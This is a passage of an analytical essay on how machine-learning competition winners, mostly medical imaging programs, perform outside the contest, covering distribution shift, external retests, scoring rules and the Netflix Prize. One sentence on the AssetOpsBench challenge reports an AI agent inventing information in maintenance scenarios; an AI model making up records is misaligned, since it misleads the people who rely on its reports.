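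But research groups also select their best model for publication, and they often choose their own test data. Contest organisers can add images from elsewhere, as ISIC's did. No one knows which effect is larger. The 2018 result compares entries with each other, so it can't show how they differ from programs built outside a contest.

A study could settle whether competitions encourage shortcut solutions by randomly assigning teams to two groups with the same images, time and computing power. One group would have a leaderboard and a prize, and the other would only be told to build a good diagnostic program. The researchers would then add and remove rulers, ink and similar clues in otherwise identical images, count how often each program changed its answer, and test every program at hospitals whose images neither group had seen.

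The study would have to compare the average contest entry with the average research program, and the contest's winner with the best research program. Comparing the winner with a typical research program would be unfair, since picking the top scorer from any group may favour shortcuts. If average entries and average programs relied on shortcuts equally, but the winner relied on them more than the average entry did, the ranking would be the cause, and a better test set might fix it. If contest entries generally relied on shortcuts more than research programs did, the leaderboard and the prize would be changing how teams work.

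## What happened when winning entries were tested elsewhere

A program that relies on a shortcut will do worse where the shortcut stops working, but a program without one can lose accuracy at a new hospital too. The general cause is distribution shift, which in medicine has three main parts:

- **Site:** another hospital has different scanners and settings, so the same fracture can look different on its images.
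- **Patients:** they may be older or sicker than the contest's patients, or have had surgery that those patients had not.
- **Prevalence:** contest organisers often collect a far larger share of scans with the disease than a hospital sees.

If x is a scan and y is its true diagnosis, the probability of meeting the two together is

P(x, y) = P(y) × P(x | y).

P(y) is the prevalence. P(x | y) describes what scans look like among patients who have the condition and among those who don't. If only the prevalence changes, we should expect sensitivity, specificity and AUC to stay the same, but positive predictive value to change. A new site or different patients change P(x | y), which can change all four measures.

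A different mix of patients can lower sensitivity even if the program reads each kind of scan as well as it did in the contest. Suppose it finds 95% of obvious fractures and 60% of subtle ones. If 80% of the contest's fractures are obvious, its sensitivity there is 88%. At a hospital where only 40% are obvious, its sensitivity is 74%.

### The neck-fracture winners at a trauma centre

*Assessing the Performance of Models from the 2022 RSNA Cervical Spine Fracture* (Hu, Patel, Ball and colleagues, 2024) tested seven of the eight winning programs from RSNA's neck-fracture contest on a year of emergency scans from St Michael's Hospital, a major trauma centre in Toronto. For the contest, each hospital had sent about as many scans with fractures as without, and the organisers had removed any that showed movement, earlier neck surgery or contrast dye, which makes blood vessels stand out. Hu and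 colleagues instead included every adult neck scan for a suspected injury. Of the 1,308 scans without contrast, 55 showed a fracture, as did 75 of the 521 with contrast.

St Michael's had also supplied scans for the contest, though none from these patients, so the test was not fully external. The research team included contest organisers and several of the winners. If these ties had any effect, they probably favoured the programs.

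Hu and colleagues set each program's cut-off for flagging a scan on the contest's public test scans, at the point where sensitivity and specificity had the highest sum, and did not adjust it for the hospital. The averages for the seven programs were as follows:

| | Contest, private test set | Hospital, no contrast | Hospital, with contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 45.9% | 4.2% | 14.4% |
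| AUC | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 67.0% | 81.9% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 92.9% | 72.1% |
| Positive predictive value | 93.0% | 35.3% | 41.7% |
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 91.8% | 73.5% |

On scans without contrast, accuracy rose slightly while sensitivity fell by 20 percentage points. This is possible because 96% of those scans showed no fracture, so accuracy depended almost entirely on them. A program that never flagged a fracture would have been 95.8% accurate.

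### How much of the drop came from prevalence

The fall in positive predictive value, from 93% to 35%, looks like the worst result in the table, but most of it has nothing to do with how well the programs read scans. By Bayes' rule, the positive predictive value is

(sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

With the contest's sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, this gives

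(0.872 × 0.459) / (0.872 × 0.459 + 0.057 × 0.541) = 0.93.

If we keep the sensitivity and specificity but use the hospital's prevalence, we get

(0.872 × 0.042) / (0.872 × 0.042 + 0.057 × 0.958) = 0.40.

In 1,000 such patients, 42 would have a fracture. The programs would flag about 37 of those 42 and 55 of the 958 without a fracture. Prevalence alone therefore accounts for 53 of the 58 points.

The observed average of 35.3% also slightly overstates how often the alarms were correct, because it gives each program equal weight and one program that raised very few alarms was right in 57% of them. Of all the alarms raised by the seven programs, only 29% were correct.

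Even so, the false alarms might not be much of a burden for a hospital. Over the year, the average program flagged about 126 of the scans without contrast, and 37 of those showed a fracture. That is between two and three alarms a week, which a radiologist could easily check.

The programs were worse at detecting fractures than in the contest, and prevalence can't explain the difference. At the contest's sensitivity, the average program would have missed 7 of the 55 scans with a fracture, but it missed 18. With only 55 such scans, chance could change the sensitivity by several points, but it is very unlikely to change it by 20. The lower AUC also means that no cut-off would have restored both the contest's sensitivity and its specificity.

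A neuroradiologist reviewed the missed fractures and often found something near the injury that could have hidden it, most commonly wear-and-tear changes in the spine, followed by low bone density. Both become more common with age, so the shift in patients probably contributed to the misses.

The radiologists' reports used as the correct answers also contained errors. The neuroradiologist reviewed 116 scans on which at least four programs had apparently raised a false alarm, and found that 10 showed real fractures the original radiologists had missed. These figures would not include any fractures that both the radiologists and the programs missed.

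### Which program did best at the hospital

The order of the seven programs changed too. These are their results on scans without contrast:

| Place in contest | AUC | Fractures found, of 55 | False alarms, of 1,253 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 36 | 45 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 42 | 71 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 39 | 93 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 17 | 13 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 42 | 224 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 44 | 78 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 38 | 99 |

The seventh-place program found the most fractures, eight more than the winner, but this is weak evidence that it was the better program. The 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity overlap, at 52% to 77% for the winner and 68% to 88% for the seventh-place program. The winner also raised fewer false alarms, so it would probably have found more fractures with a lower cut-off. Their AUCs were almost identical, and on the scans with contrast the winner had the highest AUC of the seven, 0.94. A hospital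 that picked the winner would have done about as well as it could with any of these seven programs.

The fifth-place program's decline is much harder to attribute to chance or its cut-off. It missed 38 of the 55 fractures, and the upper end of its AUC interval, 0.86, is below the lower end of the winner's, 0.87. It also did worst on the scans with contrast, where it found 32 of 75 fractures. Its AUC in the contest had been 0.95, against the winner's 0.97, and nothing in its contest results suggested that it would do so badly. It also accounts for a good part of the average loss. The average sensitivity of the other six programs fell from 88% to 73%.

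The second-place program is missing because Hu and colleagues could not reproduce its contest score from the code and descriptions its team had published. This is not evidence about how well the program reads scans, but a hospital that wanted to use it would have had the same problem.

### Whether the winners were good enough

Hu and colleagues conclude that the seven programs still performed well. On scans without contrast, that is fair for their specificity but overstates their sensitivity. Hu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which radiologists found 88% to 93% of neck fractures with a specificity of 96% to 99%. None of the programs reached that sensitivity on scans without contrast, so by that standard they were unfit to read scans without a radiologist.

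A hospital could still use these programs to decide which scans a radiologist reads first. A program needs 10 to 30 seconds per scan, whereas a radiologist's final report typically takes 33 to 43 minutes from the time of the scan. A radiologist would still read every scan, so a fracture that the program missed wouldn't be moved up the queue but could still be found. The hospital would also have to make sure that radiologists didn't read a scan less carefully because the program hadn't flagged it.

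Commercial tools can have losses of this size too. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved BriefCase, a commercial tool for the same task. Its sensitivity was 91.7% in its regulatory submission, but Hu and colleagues cite two later outside tests that put it at 76% and 54.9%. Those are drops of about 16 and 37 percentage points, compared with an average of 20 for the contest winners. The studies used different patients, so they can't show which program is best.

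Another team tested one of the leading programs at a trauma centre that had supplied no scans to the contest. They used 50 consecutive scans with a fracture and 50 without, from patients who were older on average than the contest's. The sensitivity was 86%, compared with 85% in the contest, but the specificity dropped from 94% to 70%. In Toronto, the sensitivity had dropped instead. With only 50 scans in each group, both figures could easily be off by 10 points, but that doesn't explain the whole drop in specificity. At Toronto's prevalence of 4.2%, only about 11% of the alarms from a program with this sensitivity and specificity would be correct.

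### Retests of other contests

Researchers have also retested the leading entries of several other medical contests on data from elsewhere:

- PANDA was a 2020 Kaggle contest on grading prostate cancer in biopsies. Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer*, reran 15 teams' programs on 741 biopsies from the United States and 330 from a Swedish hospital.
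- The Digital Mammography DREAM challenge of 2016–17 asked for programs that find breast cancer on screening X-rays from the US state of Washington. Schaffter, Buist and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms*, ran the top 20 on 166,578 Swedish examinations.
- CheXpert ranks programs that detect five conditions on chest X-rays. Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *CheXpedition*, took the ten best available and ran them on 420 X-rays from another institution. Strictly speaking, CheXpert is an open-ended leaderboard, not a time-boxed competition.
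- ISLES'22 was the contest on outlining stroke damage in brain scans. de la Rosa, Reyes and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Ensemble Algorithm for Ischemic Stroke Lesion Segmentation*, combined three of the top entries and tested the result on 1,686 patients from Johns Hopkins, a hospital in Baltimore.
- UUSIC25 was a 2025 contest for programs that handle several kinds of ultrasound image. Lin, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Performance of Universal-Learning Ultrasound AI Across Multiple Organs and Tasks*, report how the top five did at a Dutch cancer centre that had supplied none of the training images.

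| Contest | Programs | Measure | On the contest's data | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neck fractures | Seven winners, average | AUC | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| PANDA | 15 selected teams, average | Agreement with experts | 0.931 | 0.862 and 0.868 |
| DREAM mammography | Best entry | AUC | 0.858 | 0.903 |
| CheXpert | Top ten, average | AUC | 0.924 | 0.897 |
| ISLES'22 | Combination of three | Median Dice score | 0.82 | 0.82 |
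| UUSIC25, breast cancer subtype | Winner | AUC | 0.571 | 0.508 |

The agreement score for PANDA is a weighted kappa. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

Three of the six did noticeably worse elsewhere, CheXpert's leaders did slightly worse, the stroke programs did as well as before, and the mammography winner did better. The rows are not equally informative, though. UUSIC25's winner had little room to get worse, because an AUC of 0.571 is close to guessing. Swedish women had gone longer between screenings, and Schaffter and colleagues think this made their cancers easier to find, so the mammography program's better result in Sweden doesn't mean the program itself had improved.

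The stroke result is the strongest evidence that a contest's products can work elsewhere. The Johns Hopkins scans spanned ten years and came from eleven scanners by four manufacturers, and the hospital was not involved in the contest. The combination was built after the contest, but its three components also kept nearly all their accuracy when tested separately. The winner's median Dice score fell from 0.82 to 0.81, the runner-up's stayed at 0.82, and the third team's fell from 0.81 to 0.79.

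Some results were much worse than the medians. On the worst 5% of the Johns Hopkins scans, the third team's program had a Dice score of 0.10 or less, so its outline hardly overlapped with the expert's. The combination scored 0.45 or less on its worst 5%. Combining programs hardly changed the typical result, but the combination's bad results were better than those of the winner or the third team.

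Rajpurkar and colleagues also tested the CheXpert programs on photographs of X-rays, because doctors in some countries share X-rays this way. A doctor used an iPhone to photograph 500 patients' X-rays from a computer screen, spending at most five seconds on each. The average AUC was 0.916 on the photographs and 0.924 on the original images, and no program's AUC fell by more than 0.01. Because the patients and diagnoses stayed the same, the experiment isolated one part of distribution shift, but it didn't test how the programs would perform on different patients.

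They then tested the programs on tuberculosis, which none of them had been trained to detect. They used each program's score for consolidation, a clouding of the lung that tuberculosis often causes. The average AUC was 0.851 on two public collections, one from China and one from the United States. The best programs built for tuberculosis did better, reaching 0.99 on the Chinese collection, but 0.851 was impressive for a task that was not part of the contest.

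### When the cut-off does not carry over

If every score at a new hospital rises by the same amount, the AUC doesn't change, but many more healthy patients score above the old cut-off. A good AUC elsewhere therefore doesn't guarantee that a program will work as installed.

This happened to some of the neck-fracture programs on scans with contrast, which were absent from their training data. The sixth-place program had the same AUC, 0.87, with and without contrast. At its preset cut-off, however, it flagged 448 of the 521 scans with contrast, including all 75 with fractures and 373 without. Small vessels full of contrast dye can look like bone fragments, and vessels misled the programs more often than any other feature.

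PANDA's programs had a milder form of the same problem. Bulten and colleagues report the sensitivity and specificity of a representative program, the one with the median balanced accuracy:

| Biopsies | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Contest's private test set | 99.7% | 92.9% |
| United States | 98.6% | 75.2% |
| Sweden | 97.7% | 84.3% |

It still found nearly every cancer, but it misclassified far more healthy tissue as cancerous. It would have flagged about 63 of the 254 American biopsies without a tumour, compared with 18 if its specificity had been the same as in the contest. Bulten and colleagues suspect that this was partly due to the cut-offs, which the teams could set using only European biopsies.

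Whether this counts as failure depends on what the programs are compared with. On a Dutch part of the contest's own data, they had clearly outperformed a group of pathologists, with a kappa of 0.876 against 0.765. On 237 of the American cases, they agreed with the experts about as well as a different group of 20 American general pathologists did, with a kappa of 0.828 against 0.820. The programs missed fewer of the cancers in these cases, 1.9% on average against 7.3%, but the representative program had a specificity of only 75%, against 95% for the representative pathologist.

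The Swedish test was less independent than the American one. The pathologist who graded the Swedish training biopsies also graded all the biopsies in this test, so a program that had learned that person's grading habits would have benefited. But agreement was almost the same in both countries, which suggests any advantage was small.

A hospital can correct a bad cut-off without retraining the program if it has enough local cases with known answers. Bulten and colleagues suggest calibrating programs on a sample from each new site. Collecting enough cases is slow for rare conditions. St Michael's, a busy trauma centre, took a year to collect 55 fractures on scans without contrast, and the 95% confidence interval for each program's sensitivity was still more than 20 percentage points wide.

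The usual way of reporting results can hide the problem. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that the CheXpert programs had a higher average sensitivity than radiologists for four of the five conditions on the outside X-rays. But they made the comparison at the radiologists' specificity, which means the programs' cut-offs were set using the new hospital's correct answers. The programs could tell sick patients from healthy ones there, but a hospital that installed them with their old cut-offs might have had very different results.

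### When the ranking carries over

In the mammography contest, the top 20 programs ranked in almost the same order in Sweden as in the United States, and the same program came first in both. The rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. The contest ranking was therefore a good guide for researchers choosing which method to copy.

The mammography programs differed greatly in quality, so their ranking was more likely to hold when they were tested in another country. The median AUC across all the teams in the final test was 0.611, compared with 0.855 for the best in the main part of the contest. The seven neck-fracture winners all had contest AUCs between 0.95 and 0.97, so even small changes in their performance at the new hospital could reorder them.

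In UUSIC25's task of identifying breast cancer subtypes, one of the top five programs had the highest AUC of the five (0.612) on images from the hospitals that had supplied training data, but the lowest (0.474) at the Dutch centre. The other four stayed in the same order. None of the five did well enough at the Dutch centre to be used there for this task. Only one, with an AUC of 0.567, was distinguishable from chance there, and it had finished fifth in the contest overall.

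The contest's overall winner earned its place mostly on other tasks, such as outlining organs. The separate results from the Dutch centre cover only the breast cancer subtypes, so they don't show whether the winner would have kept its lead on those other tasks.

Rajpurkar and colleagues found that a broad score may predict performance elsewhere better than a narrow one. A program's average AUC over CheXpert's five conditions explained 78% of the variation in how well the ten programs detected tuberculosis. Its AUC for consolidation alone explained only 1%, even though consolidation was the output used to detect tuberculosis. Ten programs are too few for much confidence in these numbers, but the results fit the idea that a program that does well on several tasks has learned something general about lungs.

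The mammography contest also shows that a stable score and ranking are not enough. The best program's score did not drop abroad and no rival overtook it, but it was unfit to replace a radiologist in either country. At the American radiologists' sensitivity of 85.9%, its specificity was 66.3%, compared with 90.5% for the radiologists. Among 10,000 women, about 110 of them with cancer, the program would have recalled about 3,300 healthy women for further tests, compared with about 940 for the radiologists.

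Schaffter and colleagues got a more useful result by combining eight of the best programs with the radiologist's decision. This raised specificity in the United States from 90.5% to 92.0% at the same sensitivity. In Sweden, the combination also did better than a single radiologist, but not better than the Swedish practice of having two radiologists read each image.

### Fake videos

Deepfakes, videos in which software has altered or replaced a person's face or voice, change faster than medical images, so a detector has to handle forgers' current methods. The Deepfake Detection Challenge, which Facebook ran on Kaggle, partly tested whether entries could do this. According to *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020), the public leaderboard used only videos made for the contest, while the private test set also included videos from elsewhere, some of them deepfakes.

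The winning program had an accuracy of 82.56% on the public test videos and 65% on videos "in the wild", according to *Adversarially robust deepfake media detection using fused convolutional neural network predictions* (2021). No entry exceeded 70% on the private set. Scores dropped sharply between the public and private videos, but programs that did well on the first tended to do well on the second. Anyone who read the contest's final scores, and not just the public leaderboard, could see how weak the best detectors were.

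In a later contest, *DFGC 2022*, the top teams combined several recent networks and trained them on many deepfake datasets. But their scores also fell from the public set to the first private set, and fell further on the second.

Detectors from outside contests have done no better. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested freely available detectors on deepfakes that had circulated in 2024. On average, their AUC was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on the research datasets their developers had used to test them. Many performed close to chance. Contest deadlines and prizes therefore can't be the main reason deepfake detectors fail on new material.

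### How well contest data represent patients

Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness*, examined 458 tasks from 241 medical imaging competitions held from 2018 to 2023. Of these tasks, 70% used data from the United States, 1.3% used data from South America and 1.0% used data from Africa. The median task had data from one centre and two imaging devices. If a program is trained and tested only on images from one hospital, its test score doesn't measure how well it works at another.

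The competition tasks also used a different mix of images from everyday medicine. MRI was the most common type, used in 35% of tasks, and ultrasound was rare. Among older Americans in 2016, doctors ordered 139 MRI scans per 1,000 people, compared with 428 CT scans and 495 ultrasounds.

Contest organisers often publish too little detail for a hospital to tell whether its own patients resemble the contest's. They reported the patients' sex for 30% of tasks and gave a sufficiently detailed age distribution for 5%. For 43% they didn't name the scanner or other device, and for 49% they didn't explain how they had selected the cases.

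Reinke and colleagues see a disconnect between success on a leaderboard and clinical relevance. Their data show how much distribution shift could occur, but they didn't run any programs, so they couldn't measure how much accuracy programs lose because of it. The stroke contest suggests that the loss is sometimes very small. Its training scans came from only two centres, and its leading programs still worked when tested at Johns Hopkins.

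Competition organisers often report that programs fail to carry over to other settings. For *Why is the winner the best?*, Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues (2023) surveyed the organisers of 80 medical imaging competitions held in 2021 and received 54 responses. The organisers reported that 43% of the winning programs were better than anything before them, but that only 11% of the competitions had solved the underlying problem. They attributed the failures mainly to particular imaging conditions, such as blur (27%), to poor generalisation (23%) and to certain classes on which programs did especially badly (19%). Blur can also be a form of distribution shift if blurred images are more common in hospitals than in the training data.

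One contest in the survey imitated deployment by testing programs at 21 institutions, and at 3 of them the programs failed to generalise. Eisenmann and colleagues don't name the contest in that passage, but it was probably the Federated Tumor Segmentation challenge on outlining brain tumours. *OpenFL*, which describes software for training a shared program without pooling hospitals' data, says this challenge drew on scans from a network of independent institutions. If a new hospital were like those 21, the programs would have about a one in seven chance of failing there. The average result across all the institutions could still look good, so it might not reveal this risk.

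Organizers of some of the 2021 contests told participants which hospital each image came from, so that they could train programs to ignore differences between hospitals. Participants could not use this information to improve their results.

### Which winners get a second test

These retests cover a small and unusual selection of contests. Most winners have no outside result, and *OpenFL* notes that a winning program's performance on real clinical data "often remains unclear".

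Retesting winning entries is difficult partly because many contests never collect the programs. Reinke and colleagues found that 46% of contests asked only for results, such as a file of predictions, and before 2021 the share was above 70% every year. Without the program, organisers cannot test an entry on a second hospital's images. By 2023, three-quarters of tasks required code or a working program, so retests should have become easier.

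*Ten years of image analysis and machine learning competitions in dementia* (Bron, Klein and colleagues, 2021) reviews seven contests, all of the older kind in which entrants make predictions for a fixed set of patients. Most of the contests drew their training and test patients from the same population. The resulting algorithms were not in clinical use. The review classifies all seven as "insight" contests, meant to teach researchers about methods, rather than "deployment" contests, meant to solve a practical problem.

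Even when organisers run a retest, they rarely include every leading program. Of PANDA's 1,010 teams, only 33 applied for the outside tests, and the organisers chose 15, partly for their contest scores. All 15 had finished in the top 30. The organisers announced their criteria in advance, which protects against picking programs because they did well on the outside tests, but the results cover only well-documented programs from willing teams. The stroke retest covered 3 of 12 ranked entries, and the neck-fracture retest had to leave out the second-place entry.

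This selection probably makes winners look better than they are. Organisers who arrange an outside test are likely to have been careful with their data, and programs that their own authors can't get to run again are never tested. There could also be a bias the other way, because a dramatic failure makes an interesting paper. We can't tell how large either effect is without outside tests of winners chosen at random.

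None of the medical retests took place in routine care either. Researchers ran the programs on stored images whose diagnoses were already known, and no doctor acted on the output. Schaffter and colleagues, for instance, calculated the effect of adding a program's score to a radiologist's decision, but did not study how radiologists would change their decisions after seeing it.

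## Scoring rules that leave out what deployment needs

The outside tests in the previous section measured whether programs kept their scores at a new hospital. A program that keeps its score can still be the wrong one to install, because the score may not measure what the hospital needs.

Suppose that organisers could test every entry on exactly the patients a hospital will see next year. There would be no distribution shift, and no score would drop. But if S(f) is an entry's score on those patients and V(f) is its real value to the hospital, the entry with the highest S may not have the highest V. By installing the winner, the hospital would lose

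V(best entry for the hospital) − V(winner).

This loss changes how systems rank without lowering their scores. More test data would not reduce it, so the organisers would have to change the scoring rule.

### Early warnings of sepsis

PhysioNet, a research resource for medical signals, runs a yearly contest. In 2019 it asked for programs that warn of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. The programs went through intensive care records hour by hour and decided each time whether to raise an alarm. An early alarm can save a life, while false alarms waste staff time and erode trust in the program. The AUC gives no extra credit for an early warning and doesn't count false alarms, so Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2020), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*, describe a "utility score" that they designed for the contest:

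| Patient and time | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, more than 12 hours before onset | Small penalty | No points |
| Sepsis, from 12 hours before onset to 3 hours after | Reward, highest at 6 hours before | Growing penalty from 6 hours before |
| No sepsis | Small penalty | No points |

The score was the sum of the points, rescaled so that the best possible program would get 1 and a program that never raised an alarm would get 0. A program with too many false alarms could score below 0.

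A program's utility can fall sharply while its AUC stays the same. In a simplified example, five of 100 patients will develop sepsis, and a program earns 1 point for each timely warning and loses 0.05 for each false alarm. If it catches all five and raises ten false alarms, it earns 4.5 of a possible 5 points, a utility of 0.9. At another hospital, the program ranks patients in the same order but gives them all higher risk scores, so all 100 exceed its cut-off. Its AUC is unchanged, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but it now earns 5 − 95 × 0.05 = 0.25 points, a utility of 0.05.

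Contestants trained their programs on 40,336 patients from two American hospital systems, A and B. The hidden test had 24,819 patients from A, B and a third system, C, which supplied no training data. At A and B, the rank correlation between the entries' AUC and their utility was 0.79 and 0.84, so a higher AUC usually meant a higher utility, but not always. At C it was 0.05. Reyna and colleagues also compared the order of the entries between hospital systems:

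| Systems compared | Rank correlation by AUC | Rank correlation by utility |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| A and C | 0.94 | −0.03 |
| B and C | 0.95 | 0.01 |

The AUC ranking held up at the new hospital system nearly as well as the mammography ranking had in Sweden. But an entry's utility ranking at A or B didn't predict its utility ranking at C, where entries generally scored much lower on utility. A distribution shift caused this, and organisers who looked only at the AUC ranking would have missed its effect. Cut-offs that didn't suit C would produce this pattern, though Reyna and colleagues don't isolate the exact cause. They also mention that entries tended to do worse on the hidden data if they had learned how a particular hospital collected its data.

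The utility score also doesn't distinguish warnings that would have changed a patient's treatment from warnings about an infection doctors already suspected. The organisers dated the onset of sepsis to signs of organ failure or the doctors' first use of blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, whichever came first. An alarm could earn points until three hours after onset, so a program could be rewarded for an alarm raised after doctors had begun testing or treating the patient.

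### Putting a price on missed heart disease

PhysioNet's 2022 contest used stethoscope recordings from 1,452 patients in rural Brazil, most of them children. Programs had to detect murmurs, which are sounds of turbulent blood flow, and predict whether a full examination would find the heart abnormal.

Even a perfect murmur detector would have been a poor screening tool for abnormal hearts. *From theoretical models to practical deployment* (Krones and Walker, 2024) reports that only 150 of the 456 patients with abnormal hearts in the training data had a definite murmur, while 29 patients with normal hearts also had a murmur.

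For the second task, Reyna, Kiarashi and colleagues (2023), in *Heart murmur detection from phonocardiogram recordings*, tried to price a real screening programme. They charged each entry:

- 10 for every patient it screened
- 10,000 for every patient with an abnormal heart whom it referred, to cover treatment
- 50,000 for every patient with an abnormal heart whom it missed
- a charge for expert examinations, which rose steeply once they exceeded the clinic's capacity

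If an entry refers a share x of the patients, the examinations cost, per patient screened,

25 + 397x − 1,718x² + 11,296x⁴.

Referring a quarter of the patients costs 61 per patient screened, referring half costs 500, and referring everyone costs 10,000. The entry with the lowest average total won.

The winners, McDonald, Gales and Agarwal, later criticised this rule. McDonald, Gales and Agarwal (2024), in *A recurrent neural network and parallel hidden Markov model algorithm*, compare their program on the training data with a clinician who listened for murmurs and with the best possible random choice. The formula gives the separate costs:

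| Who refers patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share referred | Examinations | Missed cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning program | 84% | 31% | 76% | 3,140 | 3,820 | 11,050 |
| Clinician | 42% | 89% | 26% | 60 | 13,970 | 16,083 |
| Random choice | 78% | 22% | 78% | 3,530 | 5,250 | 12,581 |

The cost totals include treatment and the program's own charge. The clinician was better than the winning program at telling sick patients from healthy ones, but had a higher total cost than random choice. McDonald and colleagues warn that the total can hide whether a program has found any signs of disease.

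The formula also lets us estimate how much of the winner's advantage came from skill. If a clinic referred everyone the clinician would refer, plus a random 60% of the remaining patients, its cost would be about 11,560. That would close about 90% of the gap between the clinician and the winning program.

Referring most patients may be right if a missed case really costs five times as much as a treated one. But the result also depends on prevalence, and 48% of the training patients had abnormal hearts. If only 5% did, the winning program would cost about 2,930 per patient and the clinician about 1,715, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity. The team would presumably choose a different cut-off for such a population. McDonald and colleagues point out that many screening programmes favour specificity because false alarms could overwhelm the specialists who examine referred patients.

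On the hidden test set, the winner had both the lowest cost and the highest AUC, although that AUC was only 0.693. Other entries' ranks depended heavily on their cut-offs. The entry with the third-highest AUC, 0.682, came 28th of 39, apparently because it referred almost everyone. The entry with the highest accuracy, 62.1%, came 26th. Nineteen of the 39 entries had a higher cost than random choice would have had.

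Reyna and colleagues also retrained the entries on shuffled labels, from which a program can learn nothing useful. Eighteen of the 53 working entries either crashed or scored at least as well as before. The organisers had not announced this check, so they did not disqualify anyone for failing it. They acknowledge that healthcare costs are an imperfect stand-in for health needs and recommend adapting the formula to each population.

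Krones and Walker, whose team came fourth in the murmur task, also argue that the right measure depends on where a program will be used. They later trained a model on the Brazilian recordings to predict abnormal hearts, then tested it on recordings from an earlier PhysioNet contest. The model recognised only 9% of the normal recordings, so a clinic relying on it would have referred nearly everyone.

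### Weights that decide the winner

When a contest combines several scores, the weights can decide who wins. The CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench challenge tested AI agents on maintenance work for industrial equipment, such as finding sensor data or grouping repair orders. Teams improved how an agent planned its work in one track and how it carried out a fixed plan in the other. Each track had 11 public scenarios and 11 hidden ones, and each scenario was worth about 9 points out of 100. Eleven of the 149 registered teams completed both tracks.

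Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, give the formula for each track:

track score = 0.6 × public score + 0.3 × hidden score + 0.1 × semantic match.

The final score weighted the planning track at 40% and the execution track at 60%. The formula mistakenly combined public and hidden scores that ran from 0 to 100 with a semantic match score that ran from 0 to 1. As a result, the semantic match, which was meant to have a tenth of the weight, added at most 0.05 points to a track score. Either putting it on the 0-to-100 scale or weighting the two tracks equally would have swapped the top two teams. The official winner had 57.002 points and the runner-up had 56.775, a difference of about one-fortieth of a scenario.

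Patel and colleagues recalculated the ranking under 80 combinations of track weights and semantic-match scales. The official winner came first in only 44% of them. Some combinations were extreme and gave one track no weight at all, so the 44% is not the probability that the best team won. Most of the ranking was more stable than first place. On average, about four in five pairs of teams kept their official order (mean Kendall correlation 0.61).

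The scoring also gave the public scenarios twice the weight of the hidden ones, which is more troubling because teams had spent weeks adjusting their agents to the public set. The published scores imply that on the hidden scenarios alone, with the same track weights, the official winner would have had about 45 points and the fourth-placed team 60.

Average planning scores fell 11.3 points, from 54.0 on the public scenarios to 42.7 on the hidden ones, a difference of about one and a quarter scenarios. Luck probably explains part of this, since the organisers entered each team's best public attempt. The hidden scenarios may also have been harder. Execution scores fell by only 1.4 points on average, but the public and hidden scores had a rank correlation of −0.13. Patel and colleagues conclude that the public execution score carried no information about hidden performance. With only 13 teams,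 however, the data are still compatible with a true correlation of about 0.45.

The score also didn't depend on how an agent failed. In a sample feedback report, an agent failed three scenarios and lost 9 points for each, although it invented information in only two of them. In a factory, an agent that makes up a maintenance record is probably more dangerous than one that gives no usable answer.

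### What the winning system costs to run

The Netflix Prize produced the best-known winning entry that a sponsor decided not to use. In October 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a program that predicted its members' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own. It measured accuracy by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. According to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012), the target was an RMSE of 0.8572, down from 0.9525. More than 50,000 people took part, and the winning entry reached 0.8567 in July 2009. Fortune's *Box office boffo for brainiacs* (2009) recounts that another team had the same final score but lost because it submitted 24 minutes later.

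*Big & Personal* (Amatriain, 2013) explains why Netflix didn't adopt the final winning system, which blended hundreds of models. When Netflix tested some of the system's new methods, the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort" of putting them into use. Netflix had already taken two algorithms from the entry that won its 2007 progress prize. Together they reached an RMSE of 0.88, which gave about three-quarters of the final winner's improvement. Even these two needed substantial work, because they were built for 100 million ratings when Netflix had more than 5 billion, and they couldn't adapt as members added new ones.

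The other reason was that Netflix had moved into streaming and now wanted to suggest something a member would choose to play and then enjoy. Predicting a high rating for a long documentary doesn't help if the member never feels like watching it. Amatriain describes rating prediction as a "proxy question" that was easier to measure than the quality of recommendations, and lists popularity, novelty and variety among the things it left out.

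Netflix's decision does not show that the winner predicted ratings badly. The company was still using the two earlier algorithms in 2013, and its chief executive, Reed Hastings, told Fortune that it had got much more than its money's worth from the contest. *Netflix Prize*, a set of machine learning course notes from the University of Edinburgh, disputes that the contest failed and says it proved the value of a method that many researchers had doubted. It adds that once entries approach the limit of what is possible, small gains require large systems that may be impractical.

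Other contests have also ignored how much computing a system needs. In the 2022 murmur task, the top-scoring entry had a weighted accuracy of 0.780 and took almost 19 hours to train. The entry by McDonald and colleagues scored 0.776 and took 38 minutes. A clinic that wanted to retrain the program on its own recordings might prefer the second.

In the AssetOpsBench challenge, the tenth of the agents' runs that sent the most text to the language model accounted for 42.5% of all text sent, but Patel and colleagues found that sending more text did not reliably improve results. One team's instructions to the model were about twelve times as long as those in an almost unchanged copy of the starter code. The two entries got the same public score, but the team with longer instructions got a higher hidden score, so the extra length may have been worthwhile.

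### Why an average cannot certify safety

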